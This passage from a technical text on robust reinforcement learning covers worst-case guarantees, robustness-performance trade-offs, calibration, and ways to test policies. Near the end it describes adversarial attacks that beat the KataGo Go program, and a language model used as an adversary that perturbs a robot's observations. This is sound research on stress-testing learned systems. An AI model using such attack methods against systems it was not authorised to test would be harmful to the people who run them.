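For a linear system with quadratic costs, the exponential criterion therefore leads to the H-infinity controller for this value of η. For the robot that drifts off its line, with σ = 1 and θ = 0.125, η is 2 and the best gain is 1.155, the same as in the game against a disturber. At θ = 0.5, η falls to 1 and no controller has a finite cost. Stronger noise also lowers η, so this controller becomes more cautious, unlike one that minimises the average cost.

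### Why random actions can protect an agent

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, mainly to encourage exploration. The bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a). Entropy is zero when the choice is deterministic and log n when n actions are equally likely. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine proved in 2021 that this bonus also gives a worst-case guarantee over a limited set of changes.

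The simplest case has one state and an adversary who replaces each reward r(a) with another reward r̃(a). The adversary must keep the average of exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/τ) over the n actions at or below 1. It can therefore lower the reward for one action only if it raises the reward for another. The most harmful choice is

r̃(a) = r(a) − τ log(n π(a))

This takes the most from the actions that the agent chooses most often. The agent's worst-case reward is then

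Σ π(a) r(a) + τ × entropy − τ log n

The last term is the same for every policy, so an agent that maximises reward plus the entropy bonus also maximises its worst-case reward.

When the two actions have rewards of 10 and 9 and τ = 1, an agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed 9.31. If it instead takes the first action 73% of the time, the adversary's best response makes both actions worth 9.62.

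The protection is narrow because the adversary can't lower every reward at once or lower any action's reward by more than τ log n, which is 0.69 in this example. A shove that turns a reward of 10 into −20 is far beyond this limit. For changes in the transition probabilities, Eysenbach and Levine have a weaker result, in which the entropy objective with a modified reward gives a lower bound on the worst-case return.

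Esther Derman, Matthieu Geist and Shie Mannor approached the question from the opposite direction in 2021. They started with an uncertainty set and worked out which penalty on the policy, or regulariser, has the same effect. Suppose the errors in a state's rewards can be any list of numbers whose squares add up to at most ρ². The worst-case reward is then

Σ π(a) r(a) − ρ × √(Σ π(a)²)

The square root is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two actions, so this penalty also favours randomness. With the same rewards of 10 and 9 and ρ = 2, taking the first action 69% of the time guarantees 8.18, compared with 8 for always taking it.

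Uncertain transition probabilities add a second penalty, which grows with the size of the value function. An agent can include both penalties in its ordinary updates, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model at each state.

### Randomisation against learned adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues compared domain randomisation with learned adversaries on three simulated robots. The adversaries could only add to the robots' actions, but the tests changed the robots' mass and friction. Domain randomisation had an advantage because it trained on the same ranges of mass and friction that the researchers used to choose each method's settings. The final tests combined extreme values of mass and friction.

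Training against a single adversary didn't consistently make the robots more robust, and new adversaries could exploit the resulting policies. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If its one adversary always produces wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may then become unstable when the wind stops, and it would be leaning the wrong way in a wind from the south.

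One method trains several adversaries and draws one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to counter a north wind, another adversary can do more harm with a south wind, so the robot eventually has to prepare for both. The method combines adversarial training with domain randomisation, since each adversary learns to do harm but the robot maximises its average return over a random choice among them. The resulting policies were about as robust as those from domain randomisation, but did not tend to sacrifice performance in some conditions for performance in others. However, each adversary learns only from its own episodes, so each one gets less training as more are added.

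Later comparisons suggest that a learned adversary helps most when disturbances vary widely and the adversary controls the same quantities that change in the test. M2TD3 usually beat domain randomisation in the worst case, but not when the physical parameters could vary only slightly. On Lee and Lee's double-pole task, RARL beat training with random forces only when the pushes were strong.

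## What robustness costs in average performance, and how to set its strength

In the tests by Zouitine and colleagues, M2TD3 scored 0.68 lower than domain randomisation on average but 0.48 higher in the worst case. Designers can also measure the return lost to robustness as a drop in nominal performance, and most of the work below does so.

In the example from "Specifying the disturbance", the fast gait returns 6.90 on the floor where its risk of falling is 5% per step and 3.57 on the floor where the risk is 20%. The careful gait returns 4.14 on both floors. Choosing the careful gait therefore lowers the nominal return by 2.76 and raises the worst-case return by 0.57.

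Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the worst case comes up. If it comes up on a fraction q of trips and the rest are nominal, the careful gait has the higher expected return when

q > price / (price + gain)

For the gaits this break-even point is 83%, though the minimax objective ignores q and selects the careful gait anyway.

### Drawing the curve

A single trained policy gives one point on the curve of worst-case return against nominal return. To draw the curve, the designer trains policies at several values of κ or η, or with uncertainty sets of several sizes, and measures each policy's nominal and worst-case return. The worst-case test has to be the same for every policy, because a policy trained for a large set usually has a low worst-case return over that set, even if it is the most robust of the group.

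The designer plots each policy with nominal return on the horizontal axis and worst-case return on the vertical, then drops every policy that another beats on both. The remaining policies form a curve from the most cautious at the upper left to those with the highest nominal return at the lower right. Where the curve is steep, giving up a little nominal return raises worst-case return a lot.

For the robot that drifts off its line, the curve has a formula. With steering gain k, the average cost under white noise is (1 + k²)/2k, and the largest amplification of a disturbance is √(1 + 1/k²). Raising k from 1 to 1.05, which corresponds to η = 3.28, adds 0.1% to the average cost and cuts the amplification by 2.4%. Raising it from 2.4 to 4.8 adds 78% to the average cost and cuts the amplification by only 5.7%. The first increase barely changes the average cost because that cost is lowest at k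 = 1, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The same argument applies to any policy that the designer can adjust smoothly.

Enlarging the set by raising the fast gait's highest allowed risk changes the robust policy only once, from fast to careful, when that risk passes 15.7%. The curve therefore has only two points. Varying κ on the dock with two routes also changes the policy only once.

The robot can reach the points in between by flipping a coin before each trip to choose its gait. Its nominal return is then 5.52 and its worst-case return 3.85. If it flips the coin at every step instead, the nominal return is the same but the worst-case return drops to 3.76. Flipping once per trip requires the robot to remember the result, so a designer who considers only policies without memory will miss some of the best trade-offs between nominal and worst-case return.

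### Computing the whole curve when only rewards are uncertain

In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to avoid choosing settings one at a time. They maximise

λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return

for every weight λ from 0 to 1. The solutions are the Pareto-efficient policies, meaning those that can't improve on one measure without losing on the other. If the transition probabilities are known and the rewards of different states vary independently, one run of their algorithm finds the whole curve.

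The algorithm represents a policy by x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return, Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), is linear in x. Finding the worst rewards for a given x is also a linear problem, so duality can replace this minimisation with extra variables and constraints. This gives a single linear program whose objective changes with λ.

Parametric linear programming first solves this program at λ = 0, the fully robust end. It then finds how far λ can rise before a neighbouring corner of the feasible region becomes better, moves to that corner and repeats until λ = 1. The number of corners can grow exponentially, but the method usually works well in practice.

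Xu and Mannor tested it on a machine that costs more to run as it wears out. At each stage, the operator either pays a known price to replace the machine or keeps it running at an uncertain cost. The best nominal policy costs 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case, while the most robust policy costs 18.76 and 25.68. The robust policy therefore adds 1.97 to the nominal cost and cuts the worst-case cost by 3.60, so it breaks even if the worst case occurs 35% of the time. This is a much better tradeoff than the careful gait offers.

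When policies along the curve were tested on randomly drawn running costs, those near the nominal end had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that penalise large deviations heavily.

### When the best compromise depends on history

Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem harder, as another of Xu and Mannor's examples shows. An agent goes left or right with equal probability. In the nominal model, the left branch ends with a reward of 10, and the right branch leads to a choice between a guaranteed reward of 5 and a gamble worth 8. In the worst-case model, both branches lead to that choice, and the gamble is worth 4.

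| What the agent takes | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the certain 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Always the gamble | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| The 5 after going left, the gamble after going right | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best action at the choice between the 5 and the gamble depends on how the agent got there, even though the state is the same. An agent that went left can rule out the nominal model, because in that model the left branch never leads there, so it should take the 5. An agent that went right has learned nothing about the model, so the gamble is the better compromise.

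Grand-Clément explains that if two models differ only in their rewards, maximising the average of their returns amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with averaged rewards, but the problem is NP-hard if their transition probabilities differ.

A limit on a second quantity causes a similar problem. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) considers an agent that maximises its worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case total of a second quantity above a threshold. The model that is worst for the reward may not be worst for the second quantity, so a policy without memory can fall short even with a rectangular uncertainty set, where it would otherwise be enough. To fix this, the paper adds the running total of the second quantity to the state.

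*Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters* (Scheftelowitsch, Buchholz and colleagues, 2018) studies how to find deterministic policies that offer a good compromise between the worst, average and best cases. Even among policies without memory or randomness, the number that no other policy dominates can be exponential in the size of the problem, so the paper adds a faster heuristic to its exact algorithm.

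Their "average case" is the return in the average model, which can differ from the average return over models. For example, if the fast gait's risk is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, its average return is 5.23, but its return at the average risk of 12.5% is 4.71.

### Breaking ties among worst-case optima

A policy can have the best possible worst-case return and still get less return than it could have under the other models. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a choice between two buttons, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first model, button A gives a reward of 1 and button B does nothing. In the second, B gives a reward of 4 and A does nothing. The game ends once a button gives a reward.

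| Order of presses | Return in first model | Return in second model |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 2 |
| A, A, then B | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 4 |

No policy can earn more than 1 in the first model, so the first two policies have the best possible worst case. But pressing A twice is pointless, and the second policy is not Pareto optimal. The third is Pareto optimal, but its worst case is only 0.5, so the minimax objective never selects it.

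Grand-Clément proves that, for a finite list of models, at least one worst-case optimum is also Pareto optimal. The designer can find one by choosing the worst-case optimum with the highest sum of returns across the models.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for uncertainty sets that may contain infinitely many models. A policy is "best-effort" if no other policy does at least as well in every allowed model and better in at least one. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a state that gives a reward. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5.

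If ξ is 0, neither action ever works, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and robust value iteration rates both actions equally. For any other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, always using the second action returns 4.5, compared with 2.90 for the first.

Abate and colleagues prove that some policy is always both worst-case optimal and best-effort, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration. The improvement doesn't reduce worst-case performance, but it is possible only when several policies tie for the best worst case. The careful gait is the only worst-case optimum in its problem, so the robot still loses the full 2.76.

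### How the uncertainty set changes the price

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured how much robustness reduces average performance on two small problems, repairing a machine and choosing drug doses for a patient. They scaled the best nominal policy's return to 100 and let each transition probability be wrong by up to 0.09. For each problem, they compared a state-rectangular uncertainty set with one built from shared factors.

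| Problem | Uncertainty set | Nominal return given up | Worst-case return, nominal policy | Worst-case return, robust policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | State-rectangular | 2.19 | 85.46 | 86.62 |
| Machine | Shared factors | 0 | 90.04 | 90.04 |
| Patient | State-rectangular | 10.44 | 31.51 | 38.69 |
| Patient | Shared factors | 7.08 | 35.63 | 36.56 |

For the machine, the state-rectangular set led to a new policy that gave up 2.19 in average performance to gain 1.16 in worst-case performance. The factor set left the policy unchanged because the nominal policy was already the most robust one. For the patient, both sets led to a new policy, but the factor set's policy gave up about five times as much average performance for each point of worst-case improvement. Its break-even point is 88%, compared with 59% for the state-rectangular set.

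Shrinking the uncertainty set made the trade-off less favorable. When each of the machine's probabilities could be wrong by at most 0.05, the state-rectangular policy gave up 0.72 to gain 0.16, which raised its break-even point from 65% to 82%.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on sets of 10,000 randomly drawn models. In the machine problem, when every probability varied independently, the nominal policy averaged 97.55 and the state-rectangular policy averaged 95.79. In the patient problem, with errors of up to 0.05, the nominal policy averaged 82.08 and the state-rectangular policy averaged 74.52. Robust planning therefore lowered average performance under random errors, even though these errors were large enough to pull the nominal policy well below 100.

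### A bound on what a nominal policy can lose

Before trading average performance for robustness, a designer may want to know how much a nominal policy could lose without it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) derives an upper bound on this loss. The paper's robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. A safety value between −1 and 1 measures how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid.

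The adversary may replace the predicted distribution with any other within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε. The worst-case safety value of the best nominal policy then falls short of the best achievable by at most

2 × min{ 1, √2 × γ/(1 − γ) × √ε }

A change of this size can shift the expected value of the next state by at most √(2ε). These shifts add up over future steps, which gives the factor γ/(1 − γ). The leading 2 is there because the error can make the nominal policy look better than it is and the robust policy look worse.

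The bound is useful only for very small sets. Safety values can't differ by more than 2, so the bound gives no information once the second term in the braces reaches 1. With γ = 0.9, this happens at ε = 0.0062, where the adversary can raise a 50% chance to at most about 55.5%. For smaller sets, the bound limits how much robust training could gain, so it can save some effort.

### The cost in data

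Robustness can also require more data, depending on how the designer measures distance between models. But Laixi Shi and colleagues proved in 2023 that when the adversary may move a fixed amount of probability, σ, learning a robust policy never takes more samples than learning an ordinary one, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If σ is larger than 1 − γ, it takes only about (1 − γ)/σ times as many, which is a tenth when γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1. Fewer samples are enough because an adversary who can always send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 limits how much better one state can be than another.

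The result reverses for the chi-squared divergence, which measures changes relative to the original probabilities. With a radius of about 1, learning a robust policy can take on the order of 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as learning a standard one, or a hundred times as many when γ = 0.99. This adversary can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01 but can't raise a probability of zero, so the learner needs enough samples to tell whether a disaster happens once in 10,000 steps or never.

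Preparing for an adversary who acts with probability κ essentially avoids this extra cost, as Liu and colleagues proved.

Later work extends the analysis to long-run average reward, where no discount factor limits the horizon. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) approaches this case through a series of discounted problems and compares candidate policies learned from two separate batches of data. A policy evaluated on the same batch it was learned from needs a different error bound than a policy fixed in advance, because the learner may have chosen it for doing well in that batch by chance.

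### Does robust training improve nominal performance?

Several experiments seem to show that robustness does not lower average performance. RARL and the action-robust methods of Tessler and colleagues usually beat their baselines even without disturbances.

No policy can beat the best nominal policy when nothing goes wrong, so training against an adversary can improve nominal performance only if ordinary training has failed to find that policy. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's problems, which can be solved exactly, no robust policy scored above the nominal optimum of 100. Neural networks rarely reach the optimum, so training them against an adversary may improve their nominal performance.

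An adversary might help for several reasons. It can help the agent explore, as in the experiments by Tessler and colleagues. Robust training also resembles regularisation, and Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) note in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that regularised methods learn more stably.

A third explanation involves approximation. In large problems, designers often have to treat groups of similar states as one, which introduces errors into the values. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) used a robust MDP to make the policy less sensitive to these errors. Its bound on the lost return is smaller than that of classical methods by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ = 0.9, though a better bound doesn't guarantee a better policy.

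The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Seo and Bajcsy in which nothing disturbed the system. A simulated robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third, with mass and friction fixed. A safety filter monitored the arm's policy and took over when it predicted a failure. The arm succeeded in 43% of attempts without a filter, 60% with a nominal filter and 81% with a robust one. The world model still made mistakes and couldn't distinguish small differences in the blocks' positions, and the robust filter in effect protected the robot from these errors.

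An engineer who sees a nominal gain should therefore check whether ordinary training, with more exploration or better tuning, would produce it too.

### Setting the strength from failure records

For random failures, κ can be estimated from a log of past failures. If a robot lost 12 commands in 10,000 steps, the estimate is 0.12%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.19%. A log with no failures doesn't justify κ = 0, because even after 3,000 steps without one, the true rate could still be about 0.1%.

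The failure rate used for planning can differ from the rate in the simulator. Gravina and colleagues exaggerated the simulator's rate to give their robot practice with failures. A designer who does this has to reweight the episodes to get the right balance between nominal and faulty trips.

Accident logs are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen. An attacker may not have started yet, and can change how often to strike once the robot is in use. The break-even calculation is more useful here than an estimate of the attack rate, because the designer only has to judge whether attacks are likely to be more or less common than the break-even rate.

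### Setting it from confidence regions

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, designers can use statistics to choose the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues studied when to move a hospital patient to intensive care before an emergency in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020). They used data from almost 300,000 hospitalisations to estimate how patients' conditions change, then optimised for the worst case among the plausible values.

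Under the researchers' assumptions, both the nominal and the robust policy transfer every patient above some severity score, and the robust policy's threshold is the same or lower. The drawback of robustness is therefore easy to explain to a doctor, because it is extra patients in a limited number of beds. Letting the errors for different conditions vary separately could make the policy too conservative, so the researchers preferred an uncertainty set in which the errors depend on shared factors.

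Choosing one confidence level is somewhat arbitrary. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) allows several at once, with nested uncertainty sets, one for each level. Suppose the fast gait's risk of falling is at most 6% with 50% confidence, at most 10% with 90% confidence, and never above 20%. The worst distribution consistent with these bounds gives a 50% probability to a risk of 6%, a 40% probability to a risk of 10%, and a 10% probability to a risk of 20%, for an average risk of 9%.

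If the floor changes independently at every step, the robot can plan for this 9%. The fast gait then returns 5.52 and beats the careful one. Planning for 20% would have ruled out the fast gait. Xu and Mannor prove that the general problem also reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single uncertainty set.

Designers who have a probability distribution over models often maximise a percentile of expected return, such as the value that the policy exceeds in 95% of plausible models. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that this criterion ignores the mean, even when several policies have the same percentile value.

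Learned world models have no masses or friction coefficients to put intervals around. Seo and Bajcsy set the radius ε by conformal calibration, which uses recorded trips that the model has not trained on:

1. For each trip, measure how far the model's prediction was from what happened at every step, and keep the largest error.
2. Sort the trips by this error.
3. Choose a failure rate, say 1%, and set the radius to the error at the matching rank. With 1,000 trips, this is the 991st smallest.

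A new trip then has at least a 99% chance of staying within the set at every step. The guarantee holds only if new trips resemble the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover a robot that moves to a different kind of floor.

### Setting it from a tolerated loss

A designer with no usable data can compute the tradeoff curve between nominal return and robustness, decide how much nominal return the task can lose, and choose the most robust policy within that limit. Xu and Mannor see this as the main advantage of computing the whole curve, because nobody has to guess a weight in advance.

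If the dock robot is allowed to lose 5% of its nominal return, it can walk carefully on one trip in eight, which raises its worst-case return from 3.57 to 3.64, or about 2%. For a gain this small, a designer may decide to keep the full nominal return and fix the floor instead.

### Adapting during use

The strength of robustness can also change as evidence arrives. The robot might begin with the careful gait and switch once it is 95% confident that the fast gait's risk of a fall is below 15.7% per step, which takes 18 fast steps without a fall. It has to take those steps as a deliberate test, because the careful gait provides no evidence about the fast one. If the true risk is 5% per step, the robot has a 60% chance of falling during the test, so it should run the test away from the edge.

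Littman warned that an opponent can exploit an agent that keeps learning. Here, the opponent can behave well until the robot lowers its level of robustness. Seo and Bajcsy keep their radius fixed once the robot is in use, which avoids this problem but prevents the robot from adjusting the radius if conditions change.

### Signs of too much and too little

Seo and Bajcsy tested what happens when the radius is wrong. A simulated car had to avoid an obstacle while an unseen disturbance pushed it off course. Because they knew the true physics, they could compute which starting positions were actually safe.

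| Radius | Safe positions judged unsafe | Unsafe positions judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated value | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Calibrated | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated value | 73.3% | 0.7% |

If the radius is too small, the robot reacts late or not at all. The set is too small if real trips fall outside it more often than the designer intended, such as 5% of new trips when the target was 1%. A robust policy identical to the nominal one is a weaker sign that the set is too small, since the nominal policy may already be robust, as with Goyal and Grand-Clement's machine.

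Too large a radius makes the robot give up on tasks it could do. Its scores may look reassuringly steady across conditions, like the careful gait's 4.14, because they are low everywhere. A low score can also mean that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

Besides the size of the set, unrealistic predictions by the adversary can cause excessive caution. In the block task with varying mass and friction, Seo and Bajcsy's full method, which includes a rule excluding predictions unlike anything in the training data, raised the success rate from 44% to 73%. Without this rule, no attempt succeeded. The blocks still fell in 43% of attempts, and the rest ran out of time. The researchers found the cause by turning the adversary's predictions back into images, which showed the block falling in a physically impossible way.

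## Testing a trained policy against faults and attackers

After a designer decides how cautious a policy should be, someone has to check that the trained policy is as robust as intended. Five tests are common, and each supports a different claim.

| Test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Runs without disturbance | The policy can do the task |
| Faults drawn at random | Failures are rare under that distribution of faults |
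| A grid of changed parameters | The policy copes at the grid points |
| A kind of fault absent from training | The policy's skills carry over to that fault |
| An attacker trained against the finished policy | This attacker, with this much training, found nothing worse |

### Counting failures

The undisturbed runs come first because the other scores are hard to interpret without them. For example, a dock robot that never leaves its charging bay avoids falling off the dock but does none of its work. *GARIP* (2026), a paper on self-play, notes the same problem in games, where a passive policy can look hard to exploit.

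To test for random faults, the tester draws a fault for each run from a stated distribution and counts the failures. If the policy fails in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a policy completes 300 independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. For n runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and below one in a million takes about three million. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%.

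The limit holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. Suppose one pattern of pushes in 10,000 topples the dock robot. A test of 300 random patterns has a 97% chance of missing it. The resulting limit of 1% is correct for random patterns, but a person who knows the pattern can topple the robot every time.

The runs also have to be independent. If a tester builds ten random floors and runs the robot 30 times on each, the 300 runs cover only ten floors. Even if the robot never falls in those runs, the share of floors on which it would fall could still be as high as 26%.

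To compare two policies, it helps to give both the same 300 faults and look only at the runs where exactly one of them fails. If only policy A fails in 12 runs and only policy B fails in 3, two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time.

All these figures describe one trained policy. A claim about a training method requires testing several, because training is partly random. If a third of training runs produced a fragile policy, an experiment with three runs would produce no fragile policies about 30% of the time, and one with ten runs about 2% of the time.

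### A grid of changed parameters

Random sampling rarely reaches the corners of the range, where several parameters are extreme at once, but a grid includes them. In the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, Zouitine and colleagues divide each parameter's range evenly and test the policy at every combination. They use the mean score as the average performance and the lowest score as the worst case. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 simulated robots and six require a million.

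The average depends heavily on the range. The four-legged "ant" normally has a torso mass of 0.33, and the suite varies it from 0.1 to 3.0. About 92% of that range is heavier than normal, so a high average mostly shows that the policy can carry a heavy torso. It doesn't predict how well the policy would do on real robots, since most of them would presumably have a torso mass close to 0.33.

The worst-case score can be too high because the true worst case may lie between grid points, or too low because of chance. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 100 at all 1,000 points, single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 20, and the tester averages five episodes per point. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will be around 71, although no point is worse than any other. Running new episodes at the apparent worst point corrects the error from chance.

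A grid of this kind also keeps the parameters fixed during each episode. Tanabe and colleagues consider this reasonable for robot arms from one production line, which differ slightly from each other but each stay the same. They also consider it reasonable for a single arm that changes as it ages, because it hardly changes within one episode. Parameters that change during an episode, such as when a parcel slides about while the robot walks, need a different test.

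### Average and worst-case scores, robot by robot

Zouitine and colleagues trained ten policies per method for five million steps each, then ran five episodes at each point on a grid of three varying parameters. The results differ between the five robots in ways the overall averages don't show. Each cell gives the worst-case score, then the average score, on a scale where TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. The last column is the method of Tessler and colleagues in which the adversary blends its action with the agent's.

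| Robot | Domain randomisation | RARL | Blended actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 / 1.65 | 0.44 / 0.69 | −0.25 / 0.44 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.07 / 2.31 | 0.13 / −1.30 | −0.10 / −0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.86 / 2.08 | 0.50 / −0.99 | −0.31 / −0.85 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.04 / 1.15 | 0.44 / 0.47 | −2.22 / −0.83 |
| Walker | 0.57 / 1.22 | 0.12 / −0.35 | −0.04 / −1.08 |

Domain randomisation had the best average on every robot. In the worst case, it beat RARL on three robots and lost on two. On the half-cheetah it did as well as M2TD3, and Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is too well balanced to need a cautious policy. The humanoid results support no conclusion, because M2TD3's worst-case score varied by 3.32 between runs, over three times its lead over TD3.

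Zouitine and colleagues also ran the RARL and blended-action policies, each against the adversary it had trained with. The blended-action policies had the higher return on four of the five robots, including the half-cheetah, where they earned 10,990 and the RARL policies earned −74. Yet on the grid, the blended-action policies' worst-case score was lower than RARL's on all five robots, and lower than that of TD3, which had no robust training. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by their returns against the training adversaries, because the two adversaries had different powers. A high return may only mean that the adversary was weak.

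Rankings also change as new methods appear. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduces IWOCS, which replaces the two-player game with a series of ordinary training problems. On the hopper with two unknown parameters, IWOCS had a worst-case score of 32.68, compared with 5.33 for M2TD3. On the ant, also with two unknown parameters, M2TD3 did better, scoring 4.13 to IWOCS's 0.90. Anyone claiming that one method is the most robust therefore needs to list the robots and parameters tested.

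### Faults of a kind absent from training

A policy trained with changed masses may still fail when a joint locks. Designers can find this out only by keeping some kinds of fault out of training and using them in the test. Zouitine and colleagues' suite makes this easy because it has two sets of disturbances for each robot, one that changes masses and friction and another that applies forces to the body. A designer can train on one set and test on the other.

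A test result applies only to the faults in the test. Nobody has a probability distribution over all possible kinds of fault, so even if a policy handles all ten unfamiliar faults in a test, we can't put an upper limit on its chance of failing on an eleventh. The faults also stop being unfamiliar once the designer uses the results to adjust the training.

Gu and colleagues built this distinction into Robust-Gymnasium. Its "in-training" tests apply the disturbance during both training and testing, while its "post-training" tests apply it only after training. They tested PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on the half-cheetah, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions. Returns fell quickly as the noise increased, and fell faster when the policy had trained without noise.

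This comparison shows that training with a particular kind of noise helps a policy withstand that noise. It doesn't show whether the training helps against other disturbances, because the in-training policies faced the same kind in training and testing. Another experiment is labeled post-training but reverses the procedure, training the policies with noisy rewards and then running them without noise. Adding noise to the rewards during testing would not have affected a policy that had finished training.

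In Robust-Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues tested robust algorithms only with disturbances applied during training. OMPO lost much of its return when gravity and wind varied, while RSC was steadier than two rival algorithms on tasks with a door and an object to lift. However, they tested the standard algorithms on different tasks with different disturbances, so the experiments can't show how much a robust algorithm gains over a standard one. They used three training runs per method for single agents and five for groups of agents.

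### Disturbances chosen by a language model

Gu and colleagues also used a language model as an adversary. At fixed intervals, the model received the ant's current state and last two rewards, and output an altered state for the policy to act on. This lowered PPO's return more than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 did. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

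The language model may have chosen its disturbances well, but the experiment leaves other explanations open. The prompt specified a range for the noise, but the published code passes on the model's output without checking it, so the model's changes may have been larger than the random ones. They may also have differed in direction, because random noise between 0.2 and 0.8 always raises a reading, while the model could raise or lower it.

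A tester could separate these explanations by reducing the model's changes to the permitted size, then replaying the same changes at random moments. If the replayed changes did as much damage, the model's timing would not have mattered. The experiment also didn't compare the language model with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how close the language model came to the worst case.

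### Training a new attacker against the frozen policy

Littman's challenger test, in which a new learner trains to beat a finished policy, is the most demanding of the five tests. A careful version has four steps:

1. Freeze the policy, and state what the attacker may observe and change.
2. Train several attackers from different starting points.
3. Select the strongest and measure its success in new runs, because the runs used to select it flatter it.
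4. Train an attacker in the same way against an unprotected policy, to check that the attack method works.

If an attacker topples the dock robot in 30 of 100 new runs, the worst-case failure rate is at least 22%, with 95% confidence. If the attacker never topples the robot in 300 runs, the 1% upper limit applies only to failures against that attacker. The worst-case failure rate could be higher, because another attacker might succeed more often.

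A weak or outdated attacker therefore makes a policy look safe. For example, the developers of the open-source Go program KataGo trained it to resist a known attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a results page from the researchers who found the attack, reports that by May 2023 KataGo's network beat the original attacker in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without looking ahead. The researchers continued training the attacker against the new network, and the attacker then won 47% of games even when KataGo searched thousands of continuations before each move.

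*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for a varied set of game situations that a policy handles badly. It doesn't train an attacker or need access to the policy's gradients, so it takes less compute.

### Go programs as a test of minimax training

Go programs are an unusually favourable test of minimax training. Go is a zero-sum game, the attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. A policy that plays well against the strongest opponent should do no worse against others, so robustness needn't lower its ordinary performance.

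Adam Gleave and colleagues had earlier trained attackers against simulated humanoids that learned by self-play. Those humanoids performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from limited ability. To find out, several of the same researchers tested KataGo, which also learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

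*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo. The attacker can feed any position to KataGo's network but can't inspect its internals. During training, the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, uses the network to predict KataGo's replies, and learns only from its own moves. Amateurs easily beat the resulting strategy, but it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

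The attacker usually beats KataGo, a Go program, with a "cyclic" attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack still worked when KataGo's search was increased to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer.

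*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In one, which KataGo's developers had already introduced, a small share of self-play games started from positions typical of the attack. That share later rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

As another defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training the attacker and training KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They also trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and its rivals used. Convolutional networks process the board in small patches, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring.

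New attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
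| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

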